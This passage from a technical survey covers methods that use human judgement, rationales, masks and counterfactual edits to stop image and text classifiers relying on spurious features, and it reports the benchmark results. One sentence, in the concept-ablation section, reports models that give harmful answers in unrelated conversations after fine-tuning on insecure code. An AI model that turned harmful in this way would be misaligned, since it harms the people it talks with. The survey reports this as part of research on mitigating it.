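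The ranking depends on the class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. One neuron responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class. Such features sometimes lower accuracy instead of raising it. Models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on "car wheel" photographs with a prominent car body, probably because they labelled these photographs as cars.

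### Judging where the model looks

Instead of judging neurons, people can judge a model's attention, meaning the part of an image that most affects its prediction. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, ask only whether a heatmap is in the right place, yes or no, and only for a few images. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way and compute a heatmap for every image.
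2. Weight each image's features by its heatmap, and place the images on a plane so that those with similar highlighted content are close together.
3. Divide the plane into clusters and ask a person about the image nearest the centre of each one.
4. Spread the answers to neighbouring images, which gives every image a probability that its heatmap is in the right place, and discard the images where it is probably wrong.
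5. In the remaining images, treat the highlighted content as core and the rest as the environment. Group the images by both, then draw a sample in which each kind of core content appears in varied environments.
6. Train a new network on this sample. Alternatively, build the sample from held-out data and refit only the last layer of the original network.

There is one question per cluster, and the number of questions was at most about 3% of the number of images in the set used. Other methods that use heatmaps penalise the network during training when its heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, and many of them need an annotation for every training image.

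Xuan and colleagues tested SLIM with a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, CelebA, ISIC, NICO and ImageNet-9. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. NICO and ImageNet-9 contain everyday objects in varied surroundings. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Under "images judged", the number for the training-set version comes first.

| Dataset | Images judged | Standard training | SLIM, training set | SLIM, held-out set | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO |
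|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 / 40 | 62.6% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 200 / 70 | 47.7% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| ISIC | 120 / 40 | 56.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 66.8% |
| NICO | 40 / 20 | 11.9% | 78.0% | 73.8% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-9 | 180 / 50 | 55.3% | 68.1% | 64.6% | – | – |

A few dozen to 200 answers did about as well as full group labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, and better on ISIC and NICO. Average accuracy fell on Waterbirds, from 97.3% to 91.7% with the training-set version, and rose on ISIC, from 79.0% to 88.5%. The method needs a minimum number of answers. With 60 judged images instead of 120, the training-set version reached only 78.2% on Waterbirds, while going from 120 to 150 added just 0.3 points.

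Judging a heatmap also seems to be easier than labelling the spurious feature. Xuan and colleagues gave 120 Waterbirds images to two groups of 60 crowd workers. One group labelled the spurious feature and the other judged the heatmaps. Both took between four and five seconds per image. On average, 94.6% of workers gave the most common answer about a heatmap, compared with 81.9% for the spurious feature. On NICO the figures were 95.1% and 70.1%, but part of that difference must come from the larger number of options for the spurious feature.

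### Disabling features in a text classifier

Ranking and SLIM both change the training data. Removing the spurious feature from the model is more direct. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this in *FIND* with small convolutional text classifiers, each with 30 features before its final layer.

The researchers drew a word cloud for each feature from the phrases in the training data that activated it most. Ten crowd workers saw each cloud and chose the label it fitted, or said that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the label that the feature supported in the network, the researchers disabled it. They multiplied the weights W of the final layer, entry by entry, by a matrix Q that starts as all ones, so that the prediction becomes

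p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b),

where f is the list of features, b is a constant for each label, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Setting column i of Q to zero cuts feature i off from every label. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data with those columns still at zero.

One test used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, with the labels "Christianity" and "Atheism". Many features that supported "Atheism" detected the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Gregg. The researchers used workers' answers to disable an average of 14 of the 30 features. They then measured macro F1, a score that combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds, averaged over the labels. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on 20 Newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on an out-of-distribution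 test set of religious and atheist web pages. This would be expected if the names help the model classify posts from the forum but cause errors on other text.

In a second test, the model classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the spurious feature. The researchers measured how unequal the error rates were between men and women. After they disabled about 11 features based on workers' answers, the inequality fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

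### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

FIND depends on features that a person can understand, and in larger language models individual neurons rarely qualify. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal activations in more readable units. It approximates an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises this error together with a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active on each input. This encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing, such as female names.

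In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to repair a classifier with a method they call SHIFT. They tested it on an extreme case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting and group DRO can't help here because two of the four groups, female professors and male nurses, are empty.

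The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each autoencoder feature to zero, and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They inspected each one by reading the passages of general text that activated it most and checking which words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

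They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Agreement with gender" is how often the prediction matches the one that gender alone would give, and the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
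| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Human judgement also compared well with automatic selection. When the researchers instead used gender labels to find and remove the 55 autoencoder features that revealed gender most, accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

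Marks and colleagues say the method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. That may be true, but this experiment doesn't fully test it, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew the shortcut was gender.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove them while a language model is still learning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Once someone has identified a direction v (of length 1) that represents an unwanted concept, the method replaces the activation h at that point by

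h − (h · v) v,

which deletes the part of h that lies along v. The model can't lower its loss by using that direction, so it has to learn the task from other concepts. Casademunt and colleagues leave the training data unchanged, and they report that the method reduces reliance on a spurious cue even when the cue is present in 100% of the data.

The results so far are mixed. A workshop version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), reported that the method eliminated the spurious correlation in a gender task. In a second task, where each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions. In the later paper, Casademunt and colleagues also applied the method to models that become harmful in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on insecure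 code, and reported ten times fewer harmful answers with no loss on the training task.

### Muting features with a few labelled images

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which autoencoder features to remove without having people interpret them. People label a small number of images for whether the shortcut is present, as they would for group DRO. The researchers then correlate these labels with each feature, set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, and pass the result to the original classifier without retraining it. Someone still has to identify the shortcut before the images can be labelled.

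With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Network and dataset | Before | After muting | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |

Muting's advantage over Deep Feature Reweighting depends on how scarce labels are. With 200 images per group, the two methods scored almost the same with ResNet50 on both datasets, and the older AlexNet did better on ISIC with reweighting (66.1%) than with muting (58.9%). Muting can also work with labels for only one kind of bird. With 25 images of waterbirds on land and 25 of waterbirds on water, ResNet50 reached 81.8% on Waterbirds.

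### Units that mix core and spurious content

A feature can be removed cleanly only if it represents one thing. Some features in the surgeon and nurse classifier responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers reasonably said these phrases were about the occupation, so the features stayed on and still carried information about gender. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature with a gendered word among its main phrases. This reduced the bias further, and macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

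The same problem was worse in a classifier for abusive language, which tended to label comments about women as abusive. Disabling the 12 features that workers rejected increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The stricter rule disabled 18 of the 30 features and reduced most measures of bias, but macro F1 fell by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another.

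Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, and the SHIFT experiment suggests that they often do. When Marks and colleagues tried to inspect neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none of the neurons and abandoned the attempt. But separation isn't guaranteed. Ahsan and colleagues got steady results where particular features clearly represented the shortcut, as with ResNet50 on ISIC. The weak AlexNet result on Waterbirds may mean that its autoencoder did not isolate the background as well.

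Even a feature with a single clear meaning can be a poor candidate for removal. The flower neuron is spurious for butterflies, but a classifier of all 1,000 classes also needs it to recognize daisies. A developer would have to cut the neuron's connection to the butterfly class and leave its other connections in place.

### Features that the display does not show

Annotators can judge only the features that a display shows them. A heatmap marks a place in the image, so Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals without a specific location, such as gender or race. A different display can reveal some of these signals. Moayeri and colleagues ranked images by how strongly they activate a neuron and looked at those that activate it least as well as most. In CelebA, the faces at the two ends of one ranking differed in skin colour, which suggested that a model might associate brown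 skin with brown hair. The usual group labels for CelebA cover only gender, not skin colour.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, points out that human annotation can also miss shortcuts based on low-level patterns that people can't perceive. Adversarial training may make this worse in Salient ImageNet, because it favours neurons with visible meanings. If an ordinary network relies on a faint texture that the adversarially trained one ignores, workers won't see it.

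Autoencoders have a similar gap. In the study by Marks and colleagues, the error term ε(x) held 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect or remove a shortcut inside it feature by feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis of the Bias in Bios classifier with a general autoencoder and one fine-tuned for the subject. The fine-tuned one produced a much larger set of features to inspect, including new ones for gendered pronouns and names, which a person with only the general autoencoder could not have rejected.

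The display can also be inaccurate. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got less promising results with a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence, probably because their word clouds did not represent its features well. Larger models also take longer to inspect. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, compared with 30 in the networks they tested. Even an accurate display helps only if the viewer recognises the shortcut in it. User studies have tested whether people can do this when they do not know what to look for.

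## Marking which part of an example is the evidence

Many spurious features, such as the metal token in an X-ray or the word "nobody" in a hypothesis, appear in a specific part of the example, so annotators can point to them without looking at a model. In some methods, annotators mark the evidence for the label, called a rationale, while in others they mask the part that the model should not use.

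### Deleting the evidence from a review

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed rationales as a way to learn from fewer labelled examples. The researchers asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that recommended seeing or avoiding the film. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of eight or nine phrases in each.

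From each review they made several contrast documents, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. A good classifier should be less sure of the label once part of the evidence is gone. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review. If x is the original review, v a contrast document, w the weights and y the label (+1 or −1), the extra requirement is

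y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the researchers tuned on held-out data. Training may violate the requirement, but at a cost. Because x and v differ only in the deleted words, those words together must push the score towards the label by at least μ. If an annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review, these words need a positive total weight, and the director's name elsewhere in the review can't supply it.

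With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Adding them to only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so this is evidence that rationales help a classifier learn, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied less on shortcuts.

Classifiers trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than classifiers trained on everything else in the reviews. The unmarked text must therefore contain useful evidence too, and an unmarked word is not necessarily spurious. This is as expected, because the guidelines did not require annotators to mark everything.

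Marking the evidence was fairly quick. Three of the four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and mark a review as to label it alone, though the fourth took 4.5 times as long. Annotators differed in how many phrases they marked, from 5 to 11 per review, but at least three quarters of each annotator's phrases overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked.

Deletion is harder with images. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, where the crossing of the lines distinguishes it from a 0. Painting the crossing white or black would create new shapes, and the classifier might respond to those instead.

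### Penalising the gradient in the marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the examples intact and changed the loss. Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each input value changes. A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change there would alter the prediction. Annotators mark what is irrelevant, so A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

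Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

- The first term is the prediction error. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct label for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to label k.
- The second term squares the gradient of the log probabilities at every marked feature and adds up the results. Unmarked features contribute nothing.
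- The third term is weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameter values θᵢ.

The researchers chose a penalty over rewarding large gradients in the relevant region, because a confident model often has small gradients everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because annotators' marks may be imprecise.

As an invented example, suppose a logistic classifier has two inputs, the shape of the bird (x₁, the core feature) and the background (x₂, the spurious feature). It is trained on two examples, a waterbird on water at (1, 2) and a landbird on land at (−1, −2). The background has larger values because it fills more of the picture. The predicted probability of "waterbird" is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)). With x₂ marked as irrelevant, the second term is λ₁ (1 − 2p)² w₂² for each example. The table shows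 the weights that minimise the loss when λ₂ is 0.01, first with λ₁ = 0 and then with λ₁ = 1. The penalty row uses λ₁ = 1 in both columns so that the values can be compared.

| | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the bird, w₁ | 0.93 | 3.30 |
| Weight on the background, w₂ | 1.87 | 0.04 |
| Prediction error | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 6.71 | 0.003 |
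| Weight decay | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Probability of "waterbird" for a waterbird on land | 6% | 96% |

Both models classify the training examples correctly. Without the penalty, the background is the easier feature to fit, because a small weight on its large value is enough to predict the labels. The penalty increases the loss when the classifier puts weight on the background, so it has to use the bird.

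Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square reveals the digit, and in the test set it is random. A small network scored 55% on this test set, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. With the squares marked as irrelevant in training, it matched its accuracy on ordinary digits. They also joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated records of breast tumours, so that either half could predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. After training with those measurements marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

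Developers usually choose settings like λ₁, the strength of the penalty, by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data with the same shortcut would favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. In their tests, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference.

Annotators don't have to mark every example. On tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify, marking about 5% of the images made the network switch rules. When every training batch included marked images, marking 0.2% (50 images) was enough.

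Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody can provide marks. It trains one model, trains another with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients in the first, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits.

### A flat slope at the training points

In the logistic example, one weight, w₂, sets the rate at which the output changes with the background, so a penalty at two training points controls the model everywhere. A neural network's slope can differ from point to point. For example, the function x − x³/3 has slope 1 − x², which is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, but its values there are 2/3 and −2/3. If x is 1 for every water background and −1 for every land background, a network could use this function to tell them apart with no gradient penalty on any training image.

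*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with a small network and two input features, one of them marked as irrelevant. The trained network was insensitive to the irrelevant feature at every training point, yet its decision boundary curved between the points, so the feature still affected predictions. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. The paper also proved that for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions, setting the gradient to zero at the training points limits the effect of the irrelevant feature only if the functions are very smooth.

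Smoothness has a drawback because weight decay applies to the whole model, including the parts that recognise core features. A network trained with the gradient penalty on photographs of plant leaves used only a small region of each leaf. Heo and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing.

Other methods measure the model's reliance on the marked region differently. Heo and colleagues describe two from 2020. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to estimate how much the marked region contributes to the prediction, and tested this on the coloured patches in ISIC. Schramowski and colleagues had people correct a model's explanations interactively. They found that leaf classifiers relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf and so performed badly outside the laboratory. Both methods still depend on explanations of the model's behaviour on particular examples.

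### Changing the marked region during training

The remedy of Heo and colleagues is to alter the marked region and require the prediction to stay correct. For an example x with mask m, they minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where the maximum is over all changes ε of at most κ per feature, and multiplying by m leaves the unmarked features as they are. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network. The researchers tried three approximations:

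- adding random noise several times and averaging the loss
- searching for a harmful change by following the gradient
- passing an interval of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get an interval that must contain every possible output

All three methods work less well when the mask is large. Suppose D irrelevant features each copy the label exactly, and one core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with random noise gives the core feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.09 with 100, because the noise added to many separate features averages out. They therefore combined the search and interval methods with the gradient penalty.

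The table shows worst-group test accuracy. Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because the decoy fills half of the image. For the leaves, they tested the models on images with the background replaced by a uniform colour.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
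| Contextual decomposition | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Intervals | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combined methods did best on the digits by a wide margin, as expected from the argument about large masks. The low scores for contextual decomposition may understate how well it works, since Rieger and colleagues had tested it with a different network, pretrained on ImageNet, and a different measure of success.

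The ISIC results look less favorable when split by group. Standard training correctly classified 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch and 79.6% of cancers. The gradient penalty raised the first figure to 67.1% but lowered the second to 63.2%. Search with the gradient penalty gave 69.6% and 70.4%. Worst-group accuracy improved in both cases, but the classifiers also missed more cancers, which a clinic might reasonably consider the worse mistake.

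### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to the gradient but penalised its largest value anywhere near the training example:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ of size at most ε.

This closes the loophole in the cubic example. The slope is zero at x = 1 but 0.75 at x = 0.5, so a neighbourhood that includes x = 0.5 would reveal the nonzero slope. The researchers again approximated the maximum in three ways, using random sampling, search, and intervals that give an upper bound. Besides images, they used film reviews. They added "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two names at random in the test set. The review classifier was BERT, and the image classifiers were small networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

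| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy reviews | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Heo and colleagues' intervals and gradient penalty | 88.1% | – | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Neighbourhood, sampling | 88.9% | 74.0% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Neighbourhood, search | 89.5% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Neighbourhood, intervals | 94.7% | – | 82.3% | 71.5% |

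At least one neighbourhood version beat the older methods on each dataset, but it was not always the same version. Some results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for sampling on the leaves.

Ghitu and colleagues also tested deliberately flawed masks. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because the penalty also covered core features, while shrinking them had little effect. Annotators should therefore draw tight masks. Missing masks mattered less, and the researchers report good results with masks on only 20% of the training examples. But as with group labels, dealing with only some of the shortcuts can make the model rely more on the others.

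Some of the improvement that earlier papers credited to masks may come from weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay at its tuned strength and used fewer masks, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that uses weight decay. To isolate the effect of the masks, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, and the older methods deteriorated quickly as masks became scarce.

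### Gaze as a substitute for marks

Drawing a mask on every image is slow. Heo and colleagues reused the heatmaps that workers had judged for Salient ImageNet, but most datasets have nothing similar. For text, one possible substitute is human attention, measured by how long a reader's eyes rest on each word.

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, used this idea with BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model. Their gaze times came from EZ-Reader, a program that simulates eye movements during reading, rather than from human readers. They used the gaze times to find shortcut words. They scored how strongly each word goes with a label, once weighted by the model's attention and once by the simulated reader's, and compared the two scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the word's shortcut degree is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. They then trained a second model to imitate the first, with less confident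 targets for examples that contain many shortcut words. They also added a penalty on the squared difference between the model's attention to each word and the simulated gaze.

BERT's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.1% on HANS, a natural language inference test in which sharing words with the premise is a misleading clue. It also rose from 23.2% to 52.7% on pairs of questions that use nearly the same words but differ in meaning. Accuracy on ordinary test data did not fall. Most of the gain seems to have come from the less confident targets. Removing them lowered the HANS score to 64.2%, while removing the penalty on attention lowered it only to 68.9%.

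Simulated gaze is a rough substitute for a rationale because readers also linger on long or unfamiliar words, whether or not those words justify the label. A shortcut that readers linger on would get a low shortcut degree.

### One description for a whole class

An expert can instead describe each class once and leave the marking to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented such a method at the 2026 CVPR conference. It corrects a small image classifier in five steps:

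1. An expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class.
2. The researchers select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions.
3. An algorithm computes which pixels raised the score of the class and groups them into clusters by position.
4. GPT-4o receives the image, its label, the clusters and the description, and judges whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt turns its answer into a yes or no.
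5. The irrelevant clusters become the mask, and the classifier trains further with the loss of Ross and colleagues.

They tested it with a ResNet50 on knee X-rays labelled as healthy or arthritic. They had added hospital tags to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones in the training set. Confidence turned out to be a good guide to the shortcut, since 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample. Averaged over seven runs, worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. The gain depended on the model that made the judgements:

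| Model | Clusters it rejected that did contain a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The method also improved worst-group accuracy on skin lesions, where the shortcut was a coloured bandage. Overall accuracy did not fall on either dataset. Subsampling the groups raised worst-group accuracy further on the knee dataset but reduced overall accuracy considerably. Deep Feature Reweighting didn't help on either dataset.

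The descriptions worked differently in the two tasks. GPT-4o could not identify which part of a knee matters, so it rejected only the tags. In the skin photographs, it rejected everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that no one had mentioned. Rejecting everything outside the lesion could remove shortcuts that the expert never thought of, but it works only if all the evidence lies within the lesion.

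In a user study, 18 people agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases. The participants had a background in data science and were familiar with medical imaging, so the study gives little evidence about whether doctors would agree. Koebler and colleagues point out that some experts recognise a class by intuition and may struggle to describe it.

### Spurious features on the object itself

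A mark can separate two features only if they are in different places, and Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes aren't. Suppose a clinic photographs most of its malignant lesions under a warm lamp. The reddish tint then predicts cancer, and it covers both the lesion and the skin around it. Masking the lesion would penalise the use of the shape and pigment that a doctor needs, while masking only the skin would leave the tint on the lesion.

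In the earlier logistic example, this is like giving the classifier only the sum x₁ + x₂. The classifier then has a single weight, so any penalty that reduces the influence of the background reduces that of the bird equally. The grain that a particular scanner leaves on an image causes the same problem, because it covers the organ as well as everything else.

Annotators can't always separate the evidence from a spurious feature by marking words in a text. In "his surgical expertise", an annotator can mark only "his" as spurious. But if most negative reviews in a dataset come from a website with a sarcastic house style, the same words convey both the opinion and the sarcastic tone. To separate the two, someone would have to write the same opinion in a different tone.

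## Rewriting examples so that the label changes

If sarcasm is correlated with negative reviews in a dataset, an annotator can break the correlation by rewriting reviews to keep the sarcastic tone but reverse the opinion. The dataset then contains sarcastic reviews with both labels, and nobody has to mark the sarcastic words. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for producing counterfactually augmented data. They gave crowd workers a text with its label and asked them to revise it to fit a different label, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

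### What happens to the word "horror"

In film reviews from the website IMDb, "horror" tends to go with a negative label, although it describes a genre and not an opinion. Suppose a worker receives this invented negative review:

> A dull horror film with a feeble script. My friends and I left early.

The worker returns a positive version:

> A gripping horror film with a clever script. My friends and I stayed to the end.

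"Horror", "script" and "my" now appear once with each label, while "dull" and "feeble" appear only in the negative review.

Suppose 100 reviews in a dataset contain "horror", of which 70 are negative and 30 are positive. Annotators edit a copy of each review to reverse its label, but keep the word "horror". The combined dataset then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer helps to predict the label. A model trained only on the edited copies would learn to associate "horror" with positive reviews, because 70 of the 100 copies are positive.

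This calculation applies to every word that the editors leave alone, whether or not anyone suspected it of being a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier that treated "romantic", "my", "has" and "especially" as signs of a positive review, and "horror", "own", "cannot" and "script" as signs of a negative one. Few people would have suspected "my". After training on both originals and edited copies, the classifier no longer relied on these words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses the same principle with edits written by a language model.

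### Collecting the edits

Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each had completed at least 500 tasks, with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 wrote edits that are in the final datasets.

For the film reviews, the researchers set aside the longest 20%, sampled 2,500 of the rest with equal numbers of each label, and gave each to two workers to revise. They inspected every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2% because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 reviews. They paired each of the remaining 2,440 with one approved revision, chosen at random if there were two.

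Workers reversed opinions in many ways. Some replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. One wrote that a film's world was "supposed to be" fantastic, and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. Two workers editing the same review often changed different parts of it. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and this overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse the label without identifying all the evidence for it.

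The researchers also sampled 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, without changing the premise. They also rewrote the premise twice without changing the hypothesis. For example, one premise described students in a lecture hall, and a worker replaced "indoors" in the hypothesis with "on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

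Three other workers then checked the label of each edited pair. The researchers settled the cases where the three disagreed and discarded about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024) gives the final size as 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones, or four edits per original.

Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising an inference sentence took about four, so workers earned about $7.80 and $9.75 an hour, respectively, compared with a federal minimum wage of $7.25. The study cost $10,778 in all, or about 94 cents for each edited example in the final datasets.

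### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

The researchers trained several classifiers on the originals, the revisions, or both. The table shows the results for BERT and for a small recurrent network that reads each review in both directions.

| Training data | Recurrent network, originals | Recurrent network, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
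| 1,707 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 81.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 81.7% for the recurrent network trained on both, but its detailed table has 81.5%.)

The recurrent network trained only on originals did little better than guessing on the revisions. Even with 19,000 originals, its accuracy on them was only 68.0%. BERT did much better, perhaps because it had been pretrained on a large amount of text in which these spurious correlations did not hold. When trained on both originals and revisions, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on ordinary reviews than when trained on the same number of examples that were all originals.

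In another experiment, the researchers deleted the edited words from the original training reviews. The remaining text fits either opinion, because the workers had kept it when they reversed the label. Yet the recurrent network and the linear classifier trained on this text still classified 60.2% and 57.8% of complete reviews correctly, probably by using spurious features. BERT classified only 49.2% correctly.

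The high scores on revised reviews warrant some caution, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions. Workers who made a review positive often inserted "great", "best" or "amazing", and a model can learn such habits. BERT distinguished originals from revisions with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reviews from other sources

Tests on text that the workers did not edit avoid this problem. Kaushik and colleagues tested on Twitter posts, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of products such as appliances and software. They compared models trained on about 3,400 originals with models trained on the combined set, which is the same size.

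| Test data | Recurrent network, originals only | Recurrent network, combined | BERT, originals only | BERT, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Across five types of classifier and three test sets, the combined data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

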